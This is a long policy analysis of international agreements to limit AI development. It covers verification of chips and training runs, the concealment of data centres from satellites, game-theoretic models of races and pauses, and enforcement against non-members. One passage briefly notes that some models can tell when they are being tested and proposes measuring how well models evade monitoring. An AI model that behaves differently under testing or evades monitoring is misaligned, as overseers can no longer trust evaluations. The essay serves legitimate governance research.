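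Cheap substitutes for CFCs helped too. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the country would gain well over $1 trillion even if it acted alone. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore had a strong reason to act without the trade ban and payments that persuaded other countries. A country that expects to gain enormously from AI will be much harder to persuade to limit it.

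### How AI compares

Comparing particular features of AI with those of each case is more reliable than generalizing from a few treaties, because the choice of cases can determine the conclusion. An optimist can cite the Montreal Protocol and leave out Biopreparat, and a pessimist can do the reverse. Even the five cases here are a poor sample, because they leave out technologies that nobody tried to limit. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed its outcome.

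| Feature of AI | Effect on agreement | Closest case | What could break the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers | Mixed | Montreal Protocol | Chemical companies could sell substitutes |
| Large civilian value | Harder | Biological Weapons Convention | One AI model can do both civilian and military work |
| Few chip makers | Easier | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Better methods reduce the number of chips needed |
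| Easily copied software | Harder | Biological Weapons Convention | Germs multiply by themselves, but large models need chips |
| Fast change | Harder | Baruch Plan | Private companies, not governments, now lead the research |
| Uncertain danger | Harder | Montreal Protocol | Limiting CFCs was cheap |

Private ownership can make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect a civilian company's buildings to contain fewer military secrets than an army base, though this advantage would disappear if armed forces ran secret work in the company's data centres. Companies may also support a limit that binds their competitors. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed international limits in 1986, when it hoped to sell replacements. An AI company would have no comparable replacement to sell in place of a better general-purpose model.

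Coe and Vaynman note that governments in the interwar talks could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Any vehicle factory would then have been an obvious violation, but their countries would also have lost cars and lorries. MIRI's proposed ban on all large training runs makes the same trade, giving up useful AI for a rule that is easier to check.

Chips are the best candidate for a trade measure like the Montreal Protocol's. Refusing to sell them would put heavy pressure on a country that makes none. It would work less well on China, which makes some of its own and already faces American export controls, so the United States cannot use those controls as a new threat.

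Copying is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. North Korea needed years and a visible reactor to make plutonium, whereas a thief could copy a model's weights in hours or days and would then need only enough chips to run the model.

Negotiators spent nine years on the START nuclear arms treaty, and the missiles it covered stayed in service for decades. An AI limit that took as long to negotiate could be obsolete before the talks ended. The Montreal Protocol adapted to change more easily, because a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member without new ratifications, though industry usually had years to adjust. The Baruch Plan proposed an international authority that would lead the world in atomic research so that it could recognise new dangers, but an AI agency would start well behind the companies it regulated.

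Clear proof of danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. By 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, and the Baruch Plan still failed. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before scientists announced strong evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They could act on a suspicion because the precaution was cheap. Slowing AI could cost far more, so governments will probably want better evidence, and they may not get a warning like the ozone hole in time.

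Different parts of an AI treaty resemble different past treaties. Registering large data centres is closest to START, because inspectors would count large physical objects. Checking what people train in those data centres is more like nuclear inspection, where the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. A ban on research into better training methods is closest to the Biological Weapons Convention, since a few people could break it in an ordinary office. MIRI's treaty includes all of these, so its chip register could work well while its research ban failed.

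## Can anyone check which AI projects are being run?

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty would have to find the chips, work out what they are being used for, and look for forbidden research that needs few chips or none. They could count the chips in a known building fairly easily, but it would be much harder to find a small team with a new training method.

Many of the tools needed to check do not exist yet. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could probably check compliance with many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given political will and some help from the countries being inspected. But most of the methods they studied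 need years of further research, so governments would have to start with cruder and more intrusive ones.

| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Who bought chips | Customers and suppliers | Partly |
| Chip register | Where declared chips are | Size and location of data centres | Not internationally |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Only the outside of buildings | Yes |
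| Electricity records | Which sites use a lot of power all day | Customers' power use | Yes, if utilities cooperate |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has | Equipment and working practices | Yes, but no AI treaty uses them |
| Sensors on or near chips | Roughly what kind of job is running | Little, if the data stay on site | Prototypes |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the run matches its declaration | Code, data and weights, unless a trusted machine hides them | Pilots |
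| Interviews and informants | Whether a secret project exists | Private lives and unrelated secrets | Yes |

### Where are the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and divided enforcement into three problems: getting every new chip into a monitored data centre, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and making sure monitored data centres follow the rules. They think hidden chips are the problem most likely to defeat a treaty.

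New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the special memory the chips use. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. The treaty could require any factory that refused inspection to stop production.

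Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15% of the chips.

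Under a treaty, owners would register their chips, and inspectors would compare the register with sales records. A company that had bought 20,000 chips and registered 18,000 would have to account for the other 2,000. This check would not find chips whose sale left no record, so governments would also have to search for the buildings that house them.

Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more. A site that size uses 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. An image-recognition program by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

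Electricity records help narrow the search, because most buildings use less power at night and data centres do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Suppose analysts screened 1,000 such sites and wrongly suspected 5% of them. They would have 50 innocent sites to visit, while MIRI's treaty allows only 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. If satellite analysts independently made mistakes at the same rate, both groups would suspect only two or three of the same innocent sites. Inspecting only the sites that both groups suspected would save visits, but it would miss any secret data centre that just one group had noticed.

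MIRI's treaty requires registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but satellites can reliably detect clusters only at about 600 times that size. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, running efficiently, could perform 10^24 operations, the most the treaty allows for a training run, in about twelve days. A cluster of 10,000 could do the same in a little over a day, or perform 10^26 operations in just under four months.

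Those figures are for buildings that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government making a serious effort might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Finding hidden data centres gets the least attention in the eight proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list 15 kinds of measure for supervising known data centres, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden data centres, and two proposals have none of the last kind. On-site inspectors and a register of chip locations each appear in seven proposals. Short-notice inspections, tracking of chip production and the use of satellites each appear in six. Only the treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities, although Koopmanschap and Barten's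 own solution depends on this.

Their review covers technical feasibility, but not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, what would happen after inspectors found a violation, or whether national laws would allow the inspections.

### What are the chips doing?

Most of the proposed agreements would let companies keep running existing models but restrict training, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. People and cameras on site can confirm that nobody has moved the chips, but they cannot see what the chips are calculating.

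Sensors can provide some evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a program that identifies training from measurements chips already make, even when the chips' operators try to deceive it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses an outside sensor to measure the current flowing into a chip. Both methods are still prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study shows how often they would cause false alarms.

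A stronger method is to repeat part of the work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would check both that a declared job is reproducible and that all the declared jobs add up to the work the chips did. For the Brazilian company from the earlier example, which wanted to train a language model on 1,000 H100s for six days, the check might go like this:

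1. The company declares its code, data, chips and dates.
2. During the run, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, so that it cannot change them later.
3. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat the training between one saved copy and the next.
4. They compare their results with the company's, allowing for small rounding differences.
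5. They use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did in total, and compare that with what the company declared.

Suppose the run had 1,000 intervals and the company had lied about 50 of them. Inspectors who repeated 60 intervals chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie, using 6% of the computing needed for the original run. The declared run should take 144,000 chip-hours. If the meters indicated 200,000, the company would have to explain the extra 56,000.

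Anyone who repeats a run needs the code, the data and the model, which are a company's most valuable secrets. The need to protect such secrets limits what even invited evaluators can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Treaty inspectors could similarly see everything and report only a verdict, but the rival government would then have to trust either the inspectors or the machine doing the check.

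Building a machine that both sides trust is hard, because each will suspect the other of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding part of this problem by recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from the recording whether the owner had broken a rule. Shih, Song and colleagues, a team that includes American and Chinese researchers, note in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the available methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

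If inspectors cannot agree on any of these methods, *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort: states switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This needs no new technology, but people would also lose the use of existing models. Governments can therefore supervise the chips they know about if they are willing to give up enough. Better methods would require less sacrifice, which might persuade more governments to accept supervision.

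### Is forbidden research going on elsewhere?

A ban on certain kinds of AI research is harder to check than a limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for supervising known organisations, five for checking how people use registered chips, and three for stopping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading.

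About half of the new methods in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's treaty lets anyone own 16 without registering them, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ideas are worth using.

Inspectors could catch some of them at that stage by reviewing the code for training runs on registered clusters and looking for undeclared methods. A secret team might still invent something, but it could not use the largest data centres to exploit it without risking detection. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, although it would not stop a team with a large hidden data centre of its own.

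Scher's plan for finding secret projects relies most on informants and ordinary intelligence work. America's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. It also allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member country, but no member has requested one.

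Informants are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. Suppose each person on a project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. With 50 people, it is less than 10%. Even a large project can stay secret if people are too afraid to talk, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did for years with tens of thousands of employees. AI could make secret projects harder to detect, because a project that used AI for most of its research would need few human researchers.

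Inspectors would have more options at companies that had declared themselves. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors there, like the ones the US nuclear regulator has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI programs could check the companies' code and their AI agents' work for forbidden research, and pass only suspicious cases to a person. The companies would have to show that the programs had checked everything, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody could trick the programs.

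Some of these methods would badly invade people's privacy. Researchers might have to use monitored computers in secure offices without their own phones, and inspectors' software might read everything customers typed into an AI model. Researchers in sensitive fields might also need permission to start a project and again to publish the results. Officials could block harmless work by mistake, and Scher warns that a government could misuse the system to spy on its opponents. Informant schemes are much less intrusive, so governments could start with those.

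Scher guesses that banning the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. But Scher calls that estimate speculative and is unsure how well countries could verify the restrictions. A ban might therefore slow research a great deal without giving either government much confidence that the other had stopped.

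### Better algorithms

Compute thresholds also become less strict as training methods improve, even if nobody cheats. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after three years a fixed threshold would allow models that once needed 216 times as much compute.

Even a low threshold would not be effective for long. If training became six times more efficient each year, then after three years developers could stay within MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations and train models as capable as those that take about 2 × 10^26 today.

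That is more compute than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 Claude models. On 4 December 2026, the company said it had trained most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations") reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks a threshold of 10^26 operations, the one in California's law, would miss some highly capable models. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into better algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger.

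In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Plan A would publish new training methods on the assumption that governments monitor every data centre large enough to make dangerous use of them. If smaller data centres are enough, that assumption fails. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. How serious the problem is depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows.

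Better algorithms also make it easier to hide a project. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 H100s today. The table shows how many it would need later to reach the same result in the same time.

| Years from now | Sixfold gains each year | Threefold gains | 1.5-fold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,700 | 33,300 | 66,700 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 11,100 | 44,400 |
| 3 | 460 | 3,700 | 29,600 |

The project would fall below 10,000 chips, the smallest number that satellites can reliably find, in about fifteen months with sixfold gains and in nearly six years with 1.5-fold gains. The sixfold column may be too pessimistic for secret projects, because some improvements work differently in small and large training runs, and a secret team might not know the latest methods.

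### What could replace a fixed threshold?

One answer is to keep lowering the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. With sixfold gains a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of progress. To keep a limit of 10^26 equally strict for three years, regulators would have to reduce it to about 5 × 10^23, the size of the Brazilian company's training run. They would then have to supervise many more projects and look for much smaller data centres.

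Another option is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. If that reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a threshold would stay useful for much longer. But governments would have to accept the intrusive checks that Scher describes, and they could not be sure they had found every small team.

Regulators could also limit what models can do, instead of how much compute developers use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before developers teach it to do tasks. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect later training. According to Radar Digital's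 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss alone might lead companies to put more effort into later training, which could bring its own safety risks.

Anthropic therefore wants measures of the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. These would track danger more closely than compute does. But tests can miss an ability, and some models can tell when someone is testing them. Testers also need access to the model, so capability tests could replace compute thresholds at known companies but would not help find a secret project.

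In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. Each company would log and classify every job and publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, a slowdown cuts this share from 66% to 20%. They think the basic system would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic already publishes some figures on its use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A limit on the share of compute does not depend on the size of any one training run, though better algorithms would still let a company achieve more with its 20%.

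### What would a good trial look like?

Engineers have started testing some of these methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot system for repeating AI work on a rack of chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on a working cluster at a government-funded research institute. The institute's experts try to defeat the system without showing Lucid their plans in advance. This is a good arrangement because a company testing its own product might choose easy tests. But a state trying to hide a project could be a far more capable opponent than the institute's experts.

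A trial between the United States and China would be more convincing. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether they could check compliance with a limit on the size of tests. The treaty containing that limit took effect two years later. For AI, each country could set up a test data centre and sometimes hide a training run among permitted work, while the other country's inspectors tried to detect it.

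In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needed at least a two-thirds chance of detecting a secret effort. Inspectors with a lower detection rate would have less than a 4% chance of catching eight hidden runs in a row, so eight straight successes would be fairly strong evidence that they were good enough. Showing that they missed fewer than 1% of hidden runs would take about 300 successes without a failure. They would also need to examine many honest runs, because inspectors who flagged every run would catch every cheat. Another team should try to steal the AI model's weights through the inspection equipment.

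Governments also need to know how small a data centre they can find. Each could test this privately, since intelligence agencies would not want to show a rival what they can see. A government could hide data centres of different sizes at home and ask its own analysts to find them with the methods they would use abroad. If the analysts found clusters of 1,000 H100s within ten days, they could catch a project before it performed 10^24 operations, and MIRI's training limit would be enforceable for now. A cheat could exceed that limit in little more than a day without anyone noticing if the analysts regularly missed clusters of 10,000.

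## Would rivals keep the agreement, and what of countries outside it?

Catching a government that cheats helps only if its rivals still have time to respond. If they discover a secret project a week before it succeeds, they can do little about it. Whether rivals would keep an agreement therefore depends on both how good the inspectors are and how quickly a secret advance could give a country an advantage.

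### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the kind of race that an agreement would replace. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team that chooses 0.7 therefore lowers its score by 0.7, and if it wins, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

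The teams may also dislike each other. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team's best safety level is

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1,

where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it worries less about causing a disaster itself, but cutting corners still improves its chances as much as before.

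The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2. A *μ* of 2 means that ability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. Extra teams usually raise the danger too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

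In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by *d* beats its rival with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a bigger chance of victory. Decisiveness also changes the effect of knowledge. In one of their examples, states that can see each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own as long as *m* is below about 6, and less safe above it.

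Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the events of 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik, which openly showed a small Soviet lead in satellites, made President Eisenhower speed up an American programme he had treated as a low priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit their model, so the cases don't test it.

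The United States and China are only months apart in AI, and AI that helps to build better AI could make a small lead decisive. Openness is most dangerous under these conditions, so letting each country see the other's progress without limiting it might make them race harder. But in neither model can the competitors agree on a limit, and a government has a reason to slow down when inspectors confirm that its rival has stopped.

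### How long is the response window?

Gan models an agreement directly. One country leads in AI and another follows six months behind, advancing partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower takes longer than six months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. With research at a steady speed, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

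where *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning, and *u* is how much faster it advances by learning than by its own research when the leader stops. If *δ* is 13% and *u* is 3.9, a six-month lag takes about twelve months to close. Twelve months is also the figure in Gan's fuller model, but it is an input, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project. The model then implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

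Now suppose both countries pause. Neither develops more capable AI, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The later in the pause the follower starts a secret advance, the less time it needs to reach the leader's level. This shortens the response window, the time the leader has to act before the follower overtakes it.

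Would the follower cheat? In Gan's example, each government gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own development and both get 1.0. With *P* as the chance of timely discovery, cheating does not pay if

3.2 − 2.2*P* ≤ 2.5,

or when *P* is at least 32%.

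Faster detection costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At the monitoring cost Gan chose, spending that much would reveal a secret advance after 18 months on average. The chance of discovering it within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*w*/18), which reaches 32% at 6.89 months, so the agreement can hold only if the response window is at least that long.

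| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing, which gives it 1.0. The two countries are no closer in capability than on the first day, so anyone who compared only their best models would miss the change.

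### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

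Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable, so each country has less to gain by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. In the example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going almost to the end of the 36-month pause. A country that cheated after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

All these dates are illustrative. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for how much the two governments value survival and control of AI. When Gan varied inputs one at a time, the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring changed the date most, while the speed of AI progress without a pause hardly changed it.

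The example also depends on a less visible assumption, that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, the leader can wait out the whole 36 months, be overtaken, and still be the first to build AI that beats the top human experts. In that case, if only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating.

A 32% chance of discovery may be enough to deter a calculating rival, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, and few defence ministers would be comfortable with that. By Gan's formula, cutting the cheat's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

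The threat to restart has to be believable too. In the scenario behind the model, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race, and the rival would know it. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race has only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement holds for only about three days.

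The benefit of the pause is also uncertain. A joint 24-month pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe. If it cannot, the risk is still 79%.

### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, nearly twice the most favourable figure in the table. The rivals would probably also be closer in capability than those in Gan's model, because companies would publish their methods and both governments would raise the ceiling at the same rate. In that model, two equally capable countries can keep an agreement only if a cheater needs a long lead to win. They cannot start an agreement if the lead needed is six months, and if it is twelve, the agreement lasts 12.4 months.

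But Plan A would have much better monitoring. Inspectors inside a data centre should notice a large forbidden training run long before 18 months have passed. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's estimate is that governments could locate 98.5% of all chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's cheating country, by contrast, secretly runs its whole national programme.

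The greater danger to Plan A is probably an open breach, in which a government expels the inspectors and restarts AI development with five years' worth of extra chips. The plan's provision for each country to destroy exposed data centres is meant for that case. A simpler precaution would be to limit how many chips members add during the pause, since those chips shorten the time others would have to respond.

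A government also has to be able to act on what it learns. Friedman objects that Plan A's outside evaluators could tell officials what is happening without giving them the legal authority or the means to respond. In Gan's example, needing two months to restart shortens the agreement by eight months, so governments would have to decide in advance who can order a response.

### Who could build it outside?

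The United States and China have the strongest AI companies, but they are no longer the only countries that could train a powerful model. The European laboratory due to start in 2027 should have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips are as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, in about three and a half months. Europe might well join an agreement, but other rich countries could also obtain that many chips.

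A country outside the treaty can do damage without building superintelligence. MIRI worries that companies in member countries would move forbidden research abroad, that a few skilled researchers could emigrate and greatly help a weak programme, and that cheaper AI services from outside would lead members' companies to oppose the treaty. MIRI therefore proposes applying the research ban to members' citizens wherever they are, and paying former AI developers to work on safer projects.

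According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is well behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a halt among the leading countries would let it catch up.

Downloadable models give outsiders a much better starting point. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes that Chinese open models already support research and industry in many countries, and appeal to governments that do not want to depend on an American supplier. If the leaders stopped today, an outsider could start with a model about three months behind the best public ones, train it further, and use it to help with research.

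After that, it would be largely on its own. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Such an outsider would slow down sharply once the leaders stopped publishing models and methods. A halt that ended open releases would therefore hold outsiders back more than Plan A, under which methods would be published.

### Tools for dealing with outsiders

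| Tool | Likely effect | Main weakness | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits | Strong on countries that mainly want to use AI | Little appeal to a government seeking dominance | Very low |
| Refusing to sell chips | Strong on countries that make none | Chips they already own, and smuggling | Low |
| Banning their AI services | Makes a commercial project less profitable | Does not stop a military project | Low |
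| Broad sanctions | Uneven and slow | A determined government can endure them | Low to moderate |
| Sabotage | Delays a project | The target can repair the damage and hide better | Moderate |
| Air strikes | Destroy a known data centre | Knowledge and copied models survive | High |

Refusing to sell chips to outsiders gives the best combination of effectiveness and safety. Few outsiders could make their own, and MIRI points out that their existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Most countries with many chips also depend on trade with the United States, China or both. But a ban works only if both powers take part, because an outsider that could buy from either would have little reason to give in to the other.

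*Article VI AI chip production monitoring*, part of the commentary on the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips over the internet or using members' AI models. Cutting off most countries in this way might be a mistake. An outsider that rents chips in a monitored data centre gets useful AI while inspectors watch what it trains, and losing that access would give it more reason to build its own.

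Shared benefits can give countries a reason to keep an agreement as well as to sign it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a lagging country gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side loses something valuable if it breaks the deal. For AI, the leading countries might share medical models and computing power with countries that promise not to train general-purpose systems above a limit.

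Sanctions and force have a poorer record, as North Korea and Iran show. Force is also hardest to use where it would matter most, against countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. Hacking or an air strike might work against a small state with one large data centre, but refusing to sell it chips years earlier would have been much safer.

None of these tools would work well if China or the United States left. Either could continue developing AI with its own chips and companies, and both could retaliate against sanctions or an attack. The agreement therefore depends mainly on those two countries wanting to keep it, while chip controls and shared benefits can deal with most other countries.

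### Who would restrain the enforcers?

Governments that can stop anyone from building superintelligence can also use that power for other purposes. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would decide who could own large numbers of AI chips and which research was legal. They could withhold chips from a country that opposed them in a trade dispute, or treat a competitor's ordinary AI project as an attempt to build superintelligence. Their rivalry offers some protection, because each would object if the other abused this power for its own advantage, but it offers none against abuses that benefit both.

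Scher and colleagues suggest putting several countries in control, defining the enforcers' powers narrowly and making their decisions public. But their treaty starts with only two countries on its council, so shared control would do little to protect other countries.

More voters would help. The think tank SCSP proposes an AI body in which states have twice as many votes as companies and other non-state members combined. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many leading AI developers it has. Members would review each other's regulators, as governments already do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A member that broke the rules would suffer in the markets. These penalties are mild enough to be hard to abuse, but probably too mild to stop a government that expected to gain a decisive military advantage.

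Middle powers could also form their own coalition. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes one that would try to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, starting with trade restrictions. It would have some leverage if it included the Netherlands and South Korea, because of their place in the chip supply chain. But the United States or China could threaten its members one at a time, and a country that depends on either for defence or exports might soon give in.

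Safeguards take time, and if ten governments must approve a response, a country that cheats may win while they argue. One compromise would let a few members take reversible measures on their own, such as suspending chip sales, but require a wider vote within weeks. Air strikes would require that vote and published evidence beforehand. This would be slower than MIRI's treaty, which lets a state use force without the council's permission, but it would make an attack on false grounds harder.

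### What smaller states would want

Plan A offers other countries data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but almost no vote. Astral Codex Ten describes the offer as a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. A smaller state might worry that an offer made on those terms could be withdrawn.

Money and access would still attract many governments. MIRI expects monitoring to be a heavy burden for small economies and wants richer members to share the cost. But the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system for managing global risks also needs legitimacy, which requires that the countries bound by its rules have some part in shaping them. The paper criticises Amodei's alliance of democracies, but the same objection applies to a council of two.

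A sensible small state would therefore ask for a vote on changes to the limits, a right to challenge accusations, and a promise that members would cut off its access to chips or models only if it broke the AI rules. It would want that promise in writing after Washington's order against Anthropic's foreign users.

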